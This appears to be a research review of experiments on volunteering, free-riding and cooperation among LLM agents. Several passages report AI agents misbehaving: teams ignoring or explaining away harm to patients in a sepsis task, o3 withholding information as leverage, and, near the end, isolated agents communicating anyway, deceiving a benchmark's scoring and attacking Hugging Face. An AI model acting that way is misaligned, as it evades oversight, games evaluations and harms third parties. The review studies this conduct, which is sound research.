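Claude's decline looks like a bystander effect, but there were no other bystanders who could have done the job. The payoffs suggest a different explanation. Helping costs an agent 0.45 points in total and can bring it 0.5, so a self-interested agent should help only if it is at least 90% sure that everyone else will succeed. In a pair, that means being 90% sure of one partner. In a group of ten, it means being almost 99% sure of each of nine partners. The drop could therefore be a sensible response to worsening odds. (Muse Spark's decline is harder to read, because its share of correctly formatted replies also fell, from 44% to 13%.)

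Doubts about the other players have the opposite effect in the volunteer's dilemma, because a player who expects the others to hold back has more reason to act. Claude's behaviour in the other game therefore can't be used to predict how it would respond to a larger group in this one.

### Conformity and conventions

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) describes "cognitive loafing", in which a model accepts a group's answer instead of working out its own. Shehata and Li tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22,500 runs. The model had to follow a chain of three facts through a noisy log to find an identification code, and the prompt always included a wrong code as a preliminary guess. The background text came from the GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge benchmarks.

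The prompt also stated that zero, one, two, three or five other models would audit the answer. These auditors did not exist. When the prompt mentioned two or more, it added that they had all agreed on the wrong code.

Mentioning a single auditor, with no agreement on the code, changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. When two auditors agreed on the wrong code, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on GAIA and to 23% on SWE-bench. Gemini's accuracy fell as low as 59%, while Claude never adopted the auditors' answer.

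This is mainly evidence of conformity. Shehata and Li conclude that the claimed agreement caused the collapse, rather than the mere presence of others. Accuracy also did not fall steadily as auditors were added, since GPT-5.4 recovered to 53% on GAIA with five. And although working out the right code took more reasoning than copying the wrong one, the model lost no points by doing it, as a volunteer in the game would.

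Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied group size far more widely. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B in a naming game like the one described earlier, with randomly drawn pairs and only two words to choose from. For the largest populations, they recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents.

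Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That threshold was as low as two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another. Size could also reverse the outcome, as when a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay" but populations of six or more settled on "gay".

Agents choosing a word give up nothing and succeed by matching, whereas a volunteer's dilemma requires them to act differently from one another. Experimenters studying the dilemma still have to test a range of group sizes, because a convention that three copies of a model reach may not be the one that ten copies reach.

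### Teams of individually aligned agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied diffusion of responsibility in a setting closer to ordinary work. They compared one agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. They used five Claude models, each trained by its developer to behave safely when working alone.

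One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. They could not do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. The other was to build a news recommender that attracts readers while avoiding misinformation. The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

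| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so greater capability did not reliably reduce a team's gap.

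To look for a cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In Mythos Preview's sepsis runs, teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents that did notice harm sometimes passed responsibility to a colleague or explained the harm away.

Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing and noticing reduced the gap to 17 points, and also adjusting for fixing reduced it to 4, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the reduction therefore came from fixing, but an attempt to fix the program is so close to a safer program that this step describes the failure more than it explains it. On the news task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with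 Opus 4.7.

The study shows little about the effect of group size itself, because it compares only one agent with nine, and the team of nine also divided the work into separate modules. Programmers who never ran the whole program had no chance to see the harm, so they were not knowingly leaving it to others. Strategic free-riding is an unlikely explanation, because no agent lost points by checking or repairing the program. Diffusion of responsibility, in its narrower sense, better describes the agents that saw harm and ignored it, although they may have been following instructions to stick to their own part.

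Neither asking the agents to review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. Combining this with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks.

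Appointing a safety lead settles who should act, much as numbering the players and agreeing on an order could in the volunteer's dilemma. But unlike a permanent volunteer, who gives up some of the payoff in every round, the safety lead gives up nothing by accepting the role.

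## What differences between models show about strategic reasoning

In the ten-round game with announcements, Llama 4 Maverick players volunteered in 72% of their decisions and GPT-5.2 players in 20%. It is tempting to conclude that the two models reason differently about the game, or that one is more selfish. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The models behave differently in the same situation.
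2. The difference is stable, so it would reappear with other wording, other partners and another run.
3. The difference comes from how the models reason about the other players, and not from the prompt's wording or a habit.

If all three are true, the difference between models reveals something about their strategic ability or a disposition such as selfishness. The evidence is strong for the first of the three, weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

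### How large and stable are the differences?

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the ten games Affonso classed as cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination scores varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85.

None of the 38 games is a volunteer's dilemma. Seven of the ten cooperation games are prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games, in which a selfish player should refuse to cooperate whatever the others do. The coordination score isn't a good substitute either, because it counts how often players' choices match, and in a two-player volunteer's dilemma, matching choices mean that both players volunteer or neither does.

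The games closest to the volunteer's dilemma are two versions of Chicken, where swerving corresponds to volunteering. Affonso measured how often each model took the risk of driving straight on, and 20 of the 25 models had a risk-taking score below 0.09. Most models therefore swerved almost every time, so two of them playing together would usually both swerve. Seventeen models cooperated less than half the time in the cooperation games, and at least 12 of these must also have swerved almost every time in Chicken. A model that refuses to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma may still accept the worse role when refusing risks a crash.

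GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 do behave differently, but the size of the gap depends partly on their opponents. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly smaller models that played one another, copies of themselves and scripted programs. Opus was one of nine larger models that played only the scripted programs, with one trial per combination of game and program. The next table shows how the two models responded to their partner's previous move.

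| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the partner cooperated | 92.8% | 2.1% |
| Cooperated after the partner refused | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of those rounds in which the partner had cooperated | 72% | 31% |

Opus clearly responded to its partner's cooperation, while GPT-5 Nano hardly did. But if Opus had kept the same response rates and met the mix of actions that GPT-5 Nano met, it would have cooperated in about 32% of rounds after the first instead of 68%. (This is only a rough correction, because some partners refused in response to GPT-5 Nano's own refusals.)

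Cooperation rates also changed between versions, and in different directions, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Google's Flash models rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 57% (Gemini 3), while OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50% (GPT-4o) to 6% (GPT-5). Some larger models moved the other way. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation. That fits the four larger Claude models, which scored between 69% and 71.5%, much better than OpenAI's eight models, which ranged from 1.5% to 54%.

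Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters and randomized their order, but did not run the planned tests of different cover stories, goals and personalities at scale. Other work suggests these could matter a great deal. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared the strategies that four models produced for a repeated prisoner's dilemma when prompted to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. When both players were neutral, all four models cooperated at least 88% of the time. When both were aggressive, Claude 4.6 never cooperated and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 41% of the time. Switching the prompt from neutral to aggressive therefore affected Claude's behaviour far more than switching models did under the neutral prompt.

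Language can also affect cooperation. In a public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% in both English and Vietnamese but collapsed faster in Vietnamese. Each condition had only six to ten runs.

### Do models that reason more free-ride more?

Several studies report that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a one-round public goods game with four players and a doubled pot. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, contributed in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, but its reasoning version contributed in only 2.

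Those pairs of models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. With a 15-step chain of reasoning, the model contributed only 33% of the time. But GPT-4o had generated the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The extra steps may have given the model a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

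In ten-round games, players in groups of four o1 models averaged 740 points each, while players in groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 players rose. The o1 players contributed more when GPT-4o players were present, so how much they free-rode depended on who else was in the group.

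*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a repeated public goods game where players could join a group with the power to reward and punish. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of about 19 of its 20 tokens per round, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.

A later study, however, found that recent models almost always defected whether or not they reasoned first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected even with its reasoning turned off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated, but it still free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

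GPT-4o's result is hard to reconcile with the 96% contribution rate that Li and Shirado found, because the incentives were the same, with players in both games getting back half of what they contributed. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points and had GPT-4o reason before choosing, which probably explains much of the difference. The contribution rate depended on the prompt as well as the model.

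### Repetition, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The payoffs in the table are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, and they are averaged over the four games.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 0.07 |
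| Reputation | New partners each round, with their past actions visible | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same partners, an 80% chance of another round, and three past rounds visible | 0.59 |
| Mediation | A third party chooses for the players who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players pay one another depending on their actions | 0.80 |

Repetition did worse than mediation and contracts in this mixed population. It nearly matched them, at 0.99, when the researchers simulated a population in which the better-scoring models became more common. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators may be easier for a model to understand, whereas reputation requires it to interpret a history and infer what others will do. Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to the specific versions tested.

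The volunteer's dilemma poses a different problem for all of these arrangements. A lone volunteer already gains by acting, so the problem is how to choose that person. With three players, B = 4 and c = 1.5, a contract could have each free-rider give a lone volunteer 0.5 points. Everyone would then earn 3.5, which removes the unfairness, but the players would still have to settle who volunteers. Similarly, a mediator that had every player "cooperate" would produce three volunteers, so it would have to assign the players different actions.

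### Free-riding well requires a forecast

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, a selfish player can choose correctly without thinking about the others. In the volunteer's dilemma above, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that somebody else volunteers is greater than 62.5%. If Ann has one partner who volunteers half the time, she should volunteer. If she has two such partners, the chance that at least one of them volunteers is 75%, so she should hold back. A player who always volunteers or always holds back would therefore choose wrongly in one of these cases.

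*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows that some games require little forecasting. Against an opponent that chose at random, a model identified the opponent's strategy only 26% of the time but chose the best action 87% of the time, because constant defection was the right response. Identifying the strategy mattered more against tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's last action. The model misidentified tit-for-tat in almost half of the rounds, but learned to cooperate when it identified the strategy correctly.

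The free-riding studies mostly test whether a model can find the choice that is best whatever the others do. A model that does this well may still play badly when the best choice depends on what its partner does, as in Stag Hunt. GPT-5.2 reliably defected in the single-round dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues used, but it regularly struggled to find the better equilibrium in Stag Hunt.

A model that had learned to treat free-riding as the rational choice would do badly in a volunteer's dilemma with copies of itself, because none of them would volunteer and they would all earn nothing. Better reasoning could therefore make a model volunteer more or less often, depending on what it expects the others to do.

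### Why might a model never volunteer?

Suppose a language model plays 20 rounds with two other players and never volunteers. It may have correctly predicted that another player would. It may instead have a fixed habit of not volunteering, have misread the payoffs, or be holding out until the others give in. The table gives one test for each explanation.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
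|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | Replace Ben and Cara with programs that never volunteer | Ann begins to volunteer after seeing a few failed rounds |
| Fixed habit | Relabel and reorder the options, then pay volunteers a bonus that makes volunteering always best | Ann sticks to one label or position, or keeps holding back at a loss |
| Misread payoffs | Ask what she earns if nobody volunteers, then correct any mistake | Ann answers wrongly, and the correction changes her play |
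| Holding out | Give her new partners each round who cannot see her past actions | Ann volunteers more often, because refusing no longer influences anyone |

One test is rarely enough to explain why a player refuses to volunteer. If Ben and Cara never volunteer and Ann still refuses, she could be following a habit, misreading the payoffs or holding out until the others give in. Announcing the last round helps distinguish these explanations, because holding out can't bring any later reward. A player who was only holding out should then volunteer, since 2.5 points are better than none.

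Relabelling has to remove other suggestive wording as well as the word "volunteer". For example, the rules in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* also tell players that a volunteer will "bear the cost", a phrase that could encourage or discourage volunteering regardless of the payoffs.

Changing the cost of volunteering tests forecasting more precisely. Suppose that Cara never volunteers and a program makes Ben volunteer at random in 80% of rounds. With B = 4, Ann should volunteer if it costs less than 0.8 points and hold back if it costs more. If she has worked out Ben's rate, her behaviour should change near that point. If she were following a fixed habit, she would act the same way whatever the cost.

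Experimenters can also ask Ann for her forecast. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's action is a best response to its stated belief. If the model considers several possibilities, the method converts the model's description of how likely each one is into weights and calculates which action has the highest expected payoff. This tests consistency but not accuracy, so experimenters must also compare the forecast with what the partners do.

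*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) separates a model's forecast, its response to that forecast and its payoff in hide-and-seek. The seeker gains by matching the other player's choice, while the hider gains by choosing differently, much like a player in the volunteer's dilemma. Payoffs alone can hide mistakes because two errors may cancel out. If Ann wrongly expects nobody else to volunteer, she should volunteer herself, but if she holds back and Ben volunteers, she still gets the full 4 points.

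Asking a model to predict its partner's moves can change how it plays. GPT-4, for example, began to alternate only after it was asked to make such predictions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* avoids this problem by questioning the model separately and keeping the answers out of the game.

That study applies several of these tests to the opposite puzzle of why models keep contributing when they have nothing to gain. In its collective-risk game, the group does best by contributing nothing when the risk of losing its remaining money is below 50%, and by contributing exactly the target amount when the risk is above 50%.

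Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Replacing words such as "must" and "disaster" with neutral ones did not change the pattern, so the wording was not the main cause. Several models correctly identified which of two strategies paid more and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing nearly the same amount, so a failure to understand the payoffs does not fully explain the pattern either.

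Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own cash mattered. Some contributions that looked like habit may therefore have come from the models' assumptions about their goal. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk, as the incentives required.

The existing results for the volunteer's dilemma do not rule out most of the rival explanations. These results include GPT-5.2's rising rate of broken announcements and the finding that small models volunteer less after further training.

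### Having models write their strategies as code

Another approach is to ask a model for its whole strategy in advance. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a Python program. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. Across three games, the models produced 9,216 programs.

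A program can be tested in situations that might never come up in ordinary play. Willis and colleagues used games with four players and seven rounds, in which each program saw only how many of its three opponents had cooperated. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in each round, so the possible histories before the seven decisions number

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ + 4⁶ = 5,461.

They ran every program 30 times on each history and recorded how often it cooperated, because some programs made random choices. A three-player volunteer's dilemma with named players would have the same number of histories, since two opponents with two options each also give four possibilities per round.

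Running the programs on every possible history could distinguish strategies that look identical in play. One program might never volunteer, another might volunteer after two failed rounds, and a third might volunteer only in the last round if nobody else ever had. If Ben or Cara volunteered in every round, none of the three programs would ever volunteer.

One of the games Willis and colleagues used is close to the volunteer's dilemma. Each player who holds back keeps 1 point, and everyone gets 2 points if enough players contribute. This would be a volunteer's dilemma with B = 2 and c = 1 if one contributor were enough, but the researchers required half of the group to contribute, or two players out of four.

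The programs suggest that the models took account of the game's structure. In the public goods game, few programs cooperated when their opponents were defecting. In the threshold game, many more contributed after their opponents had held back and held back after their opponents had contributed, which makes sense when extra contributions are wasted.

The models still misjudged how much to contribute. Averaged over all histories, the group-minded programs contributed 70% to 91% of the time, although only half of the players needed to. The selfish programs contributed 19% to 24% of the time. These averages give every history equal weight, including many that would rarely occur, so they do not predict how often the programs would contribute in a real game.

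A rule that works in one game can be harmful in another. One of Claude's programs for the public goods game always cooperated if at least half of its opponents had cooperated in the previous round, but only 25% of the time if almost none had. In a volunteer's dilemma, that program would volunteer needlessly when others already were, and would usually hold back when the group most needed a volunteer.

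Code shows what a strategy does, but not why the model wrote it. A model may also play differently from the program it wrote when it chooses one round at a time. Willis and colleagues kept any program that ran, even if its strategic logic was faulty, so some odd behaviour could come from mistakes in translating the description into code.

### Can a model's stated reasons settle the question?

Ann's stated reasons can help explain why she holds back, but they don't always match her action. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o recognized that one option was best whatever the others did, and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

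Even when a model's stated reasons fit its actions, they can be interpreted in more than one way. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds in the games that Affonso studied, and its explanations mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. Gemini 3 models wrote about trust until round 9, then wrote about defecting in round 10 and defected. Their vocabulary changed with their behaviour, so it adds little evidence about what caused that behaviour.

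A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers do not accurately reflect. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared three open-weight models' answers about hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's strategy, with the results of probes, simple statistical tools trained to recover the correct answer from the models' internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tasks.

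So a wrong forecast from Ann would not prove that she had missed Ben's pattern. But a successful probe shows only that the information was present, and the model may not have used it. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to favour a particular belief, the models' actions changed only weakly. In about 95% of games, the models would have earned more by acting optimally on the beliefs the probes found. The models also favoured options labelled with particular letters, which partly explained their poor choices.

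Beliefs written into the prompt influenced actions more strongly than internal beliefs did, although neither consistently led to higher payoffs. A written forecast can therefore influence the action that follows it, even if it leaves out other causes of that action.

Experimenters can treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. If Ann writes that she is holding back because Ben always volunteers, they can edit the record to show that Ben has stopped volunteering. If she still holds back, her stated reason cannot be the whole explanation.

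Tewolde reports that models generally cooperated more when told that their partner made similar decisions to their own, but it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful comparison or a random one. The increase in cooperation therefore may not reflect superrational reasoning, even though it resembles it.

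## Whether behaviour in the game predicts behaviour at work

Teams of AI agents already write software and analyse data, and their work includes chores that any one member could do for everybody. If volunteering in the game predicted who does those chores, developers could test models cheaply before putting them in a team. For that prediction to hold, the job would have to resemble the game in how much volunteers give up relative to the benefit, how much agents see of one another's actions, and the absence of a manager assigning the work.

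### A broken test

Suppose five coding agents are adding separate features to one program. An automatic test that checks everyone's code has broken, for a reason unrelated to their work, and all five notice. Repairing it takes one agent 15 minutes and saves each agent 40 minutes of working around the fault.

| In the game | In the team |
|---|---|
| Benefit, B | The 40 minutes that each agent saves |
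| Cost, c | The 15 minutes that a repair takes |
| Provision | At least one agent repairs the test |
| Failed round | Nobody repairs it, and all five work around it |
| Redundant volunteering | A second agent also repairs it and wastes 15 minutes |

The team saves 185 minutes if one agent repairs the broken test, 125 if all five do, and none if nobody does. The group size and cost ratio are the same as in M3-Bench, so the test stays broken 29% of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

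The 37.5% figure assumes that each agent cares only about its own time. An agent that wants to save the team as much time as possible should make the repair if the chance that nobody else will is above 7.5%. Even agents with the right goal and the right cost ratio may behave differently in the game than at work, because the size of the payoffs also matters. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which covers 12,000 pairs of players, finds that multiplying every payoff by the same factor changes how often models cooperate, by an amount that depends on the model and the language.

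Coordination could be easier at work than in the game because agents can see what others are doing. Players in the game usually choose at the same moment, but a coding agent can post a note that it has started the repair, and the others can then hold back. An agent can also wait and check again later, so a failure to act may cause only a delay. If a manager assigns the repair, as the safety leads in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams could do for safety problems, the agents no longer face a volunteer's dilemma.

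Anthropic describes a real project in which a team of Claude agents without a manager wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. InfoQ (2026) reports that each agent usually took on the next most obvious problem. This worked well while many different tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

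The agents were volunteering redundantly, but they had no reason to free-ride, since fixing bugs was their job. The redundancy also did more harm than it does in the game, where a second volunteer wastes effort but leaves the benefit intact. For a team like this, how often a model's copies volunteer at the same time may be more informative than their willingness to volunteer.

### Do game scores predict results on team tasks?

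No study found by early December 2026 compares models' play in the volunteer's dilemma with how they share chores at work. The closest is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), in which 41 open-weight models played six other cooperation games. Teams of agents running on each model then shared a budget while analysing data and writing a scientific report. A language model judge scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

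The table shows how much the predicted scores changed when a measure of a model's behaviour in a game rose by one standard deviation, which reflects how widely the models varied. The estimates adjust for model size and scores on standard benchmarks.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
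| Larger contributions to the group in a public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Larger contributions in a collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Larger withdrawals from a pool shared by two teams | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that game behaviour robustly predicts performance, but models that contributed more in the public goods game tended to produce less accurate and less complete reports. The collective-risk game most resembles the volunteer's dilemma, because contributions beyond the target add no benefit. Its associations with performance were the smallest of the six.

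The estimates are also less certain than they look, because the game scores differ only between models. This leaves 41 cases for estimating how six game scores and five other model characteristics relate to behaviour at work. The published equation has no term for any remaining differences between models, so the margins of error are probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues present the results as associations, not as evidence of cause.

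One of their experiments suggests that better play doesn't always lead to better work. Prompting agents to consider what others might be thinking brought them closer to the best group outcome in the games. In the science tasks, the same kind of prompt improved completeness but not accuracy or quality. The agents in the science tasks also had assigned roles, and the scores measured their reports, not who took on shared chores.

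Affonso proposes game tests as a complement to capability benchmarks for agents that will do business, but calls for research on whether behaviour in the games carries over to conversations with real money at stake.

### When helping is free

An agent may withhold help even when it would lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave teams of ten agents tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Over 20 rounds, agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was prompted to maximize the whole team's revenue and to cooperate.

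A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task immediately. Teams of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, completed 34 (17% as many), while teams of the weaker o3-mini completed 103 (50%). Capability did not predict performance across the eight models tested, but eight are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When software made all the requests, agents still had to decide whether to send what others needed, so a poor result pointed to unwillingness. When software answered all the requests, agents still had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a poor result pointed to incompetence. The table gives the tasks completed as a share of the program's total.

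| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

There is strong evidence that o3 withheld information. It did almost perfectly when software shared the information, but badly when it had to do so itself. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at getting what it needed.

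Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence is weaker. Its output fell by two thirds when software took over making requests, although its willingness to share should have affected output in both conditions. With nothing automated, it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained language like o3's. When software made the requests, o3-mini also submitted a smaller share of the tasks for which it had every piece, and submitting a task doesn't involve sharing. The larger number of messages may have confused it.

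Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **A bonus** worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100.
- **An explicit procedure** (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%.
- **Hiding other agents' earnings**, along with public messages and each agent's own past notes, raised GPT-5 mini's output by 49%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, although the margins of error overlapped.

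The procedure included an order to share, so it may have worked by turning a general goal into a specific duty. The paper describes it as a remedy for incompetence, but GPT-5 mini was already competent when software answered its requests.

A bonus would have a drawback in the volunteer's dilemma, because it would attract extra volunteers. In the broken-test example, a bonus worth 5 minutes to each agent that makes the repair would cut the failure rate in the mixed equilibrium from 29% to 18%. It would also raise the average number of redundant repairs from 0.38 to 0.64. The team would save 143 minutes on average instead of 125, still well short of the 185 it would save if exactly one agent made the repair.

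### When helping has a cost

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied help that does require some sacrifice. They tested five models in seven work settings for behaviour consistent with welfare regard, which they define as taking account of what is good or bad for others for those others' sake, not because they are useful. Claude Opus 4.8 showed such behaviour 38% of the time on average, and the other four models 27% to 32%. The researchers worked through the Anthropic Fellows Program and at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

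These averages don show how much the models' behaviour differs between kinds of help. In one setting, an agent's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and a colleague can't run any jobs unless the agent gives up some of its places. Grok 4.3 gave up places most readily, followed by GPT-5.5. But Grok never comforted a colleague that was struggling with a proof, while Kimi K3 did so most often. If one kind of help at work doesn't reliably predict another, a single game score is unlikely to predict them all.

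An agent's role may also affect how much it helps others. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subordinate agent in 43% of trials and a struggling equal in 14%. The situations differed in other ways, since the subordinate had received hostile comments about its work. Even so, a game between equals might understate how much a model would help as a manager.

Cassel and colleagues had Claude monitor conversations in which one agent was abusing another. Claude could step in, but they warned it in the prompt that doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. In three of the six conversations they tested, Claude always stepped in when fewer than three others would go unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose towards 200. The number made no difference in the other three. A volunteer in the game gives up its own points, but Claude lost nothing by stepping in, so this test shows how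 Claude weighs one group's needs against another's.

The other agent's identity also affected behaviour. In a setting where Claude could share resources, it did so 51% of the time when GPT-5.5 was labelled "Opus 4.8", and 15% of the time when the real Opus 4.8 was labelled "GPT-5.5". The label had a clear effect, but the actual model had no significant effect. Gemini also favoured its own family on average, but Grok treated other Grok models worse. Most experiments with the volunteer's dilemma use copies of one model, so their results may not hold for teams of models from different companies.

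### Why helping does not reveal a motive

Claude helped more when a colleague expressed more distress, and less often when helping meant giving up more. This pattern could come from genuine concern, but Claude may also have learned to follow human norms of politeness, to avoid anything that resembles harm, or to assume that all the agents share a goal. Training a model to help people could also make it help other models.

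Claude's explanations do not establish why it shared or refused. It usually justified sharing as the efficient choice when the other agent was labelled as Claude, and usually justified refusing as a need to focus on its own task when the agent was labelled as another company's model. The situations were otherwise identical, and its explanations seldom mentioned the label. Cassel and colleagues therefore call what they measured "apparent welfare regard".

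### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents have also put themselves at risk for a group outside planned experiments on cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Many worked together to deceive the benchmark's automatic scoring, and their project grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

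In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that some agents agreed to experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. Several of these agents ended their runs early as a result.

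This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, because one agent gave something up and many could use what it learned. But it often gave up less than the word "sacrifice" suggests. The agents doing the recruiting looked for others with little budget left, and told some of them that they had no score left to lose. In the game's terms, they were looking for the volunteer with the lowest cost, c, as groups of people often do when costs differ.

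The recruiters sometimes applied heavy pressure, and a few agents coordinated much of the work, so the volunteers did not always choose freely or as equals. Cotra's personal view, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is that the agents didn't free-ride and were often eager to help. The investigation does not report how many agents refused requests to help, so we can't calculate a volunteering rate to compare with the game's.

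In November, i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reported three possible explanations for the agents' sacrifices from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure because training had made them agreeable, they may have imitated the self-sacrifice in human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have thought of the whole group as themselves. Researchers could test the first explanation by removing the recruiters. If it is right, sacrifices should become much rarer.

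### When volunteering does harm

The payoffs in the volunteer's dilemma count only effects on the players, so a successful round is good for the group but not necessarily for anyone else. An agent that gives up time to repair a broken test helps its team and the people who use the program. But the agents that risked their tasks in July helped their group cheat, and more free-riding would have slowed the group down.

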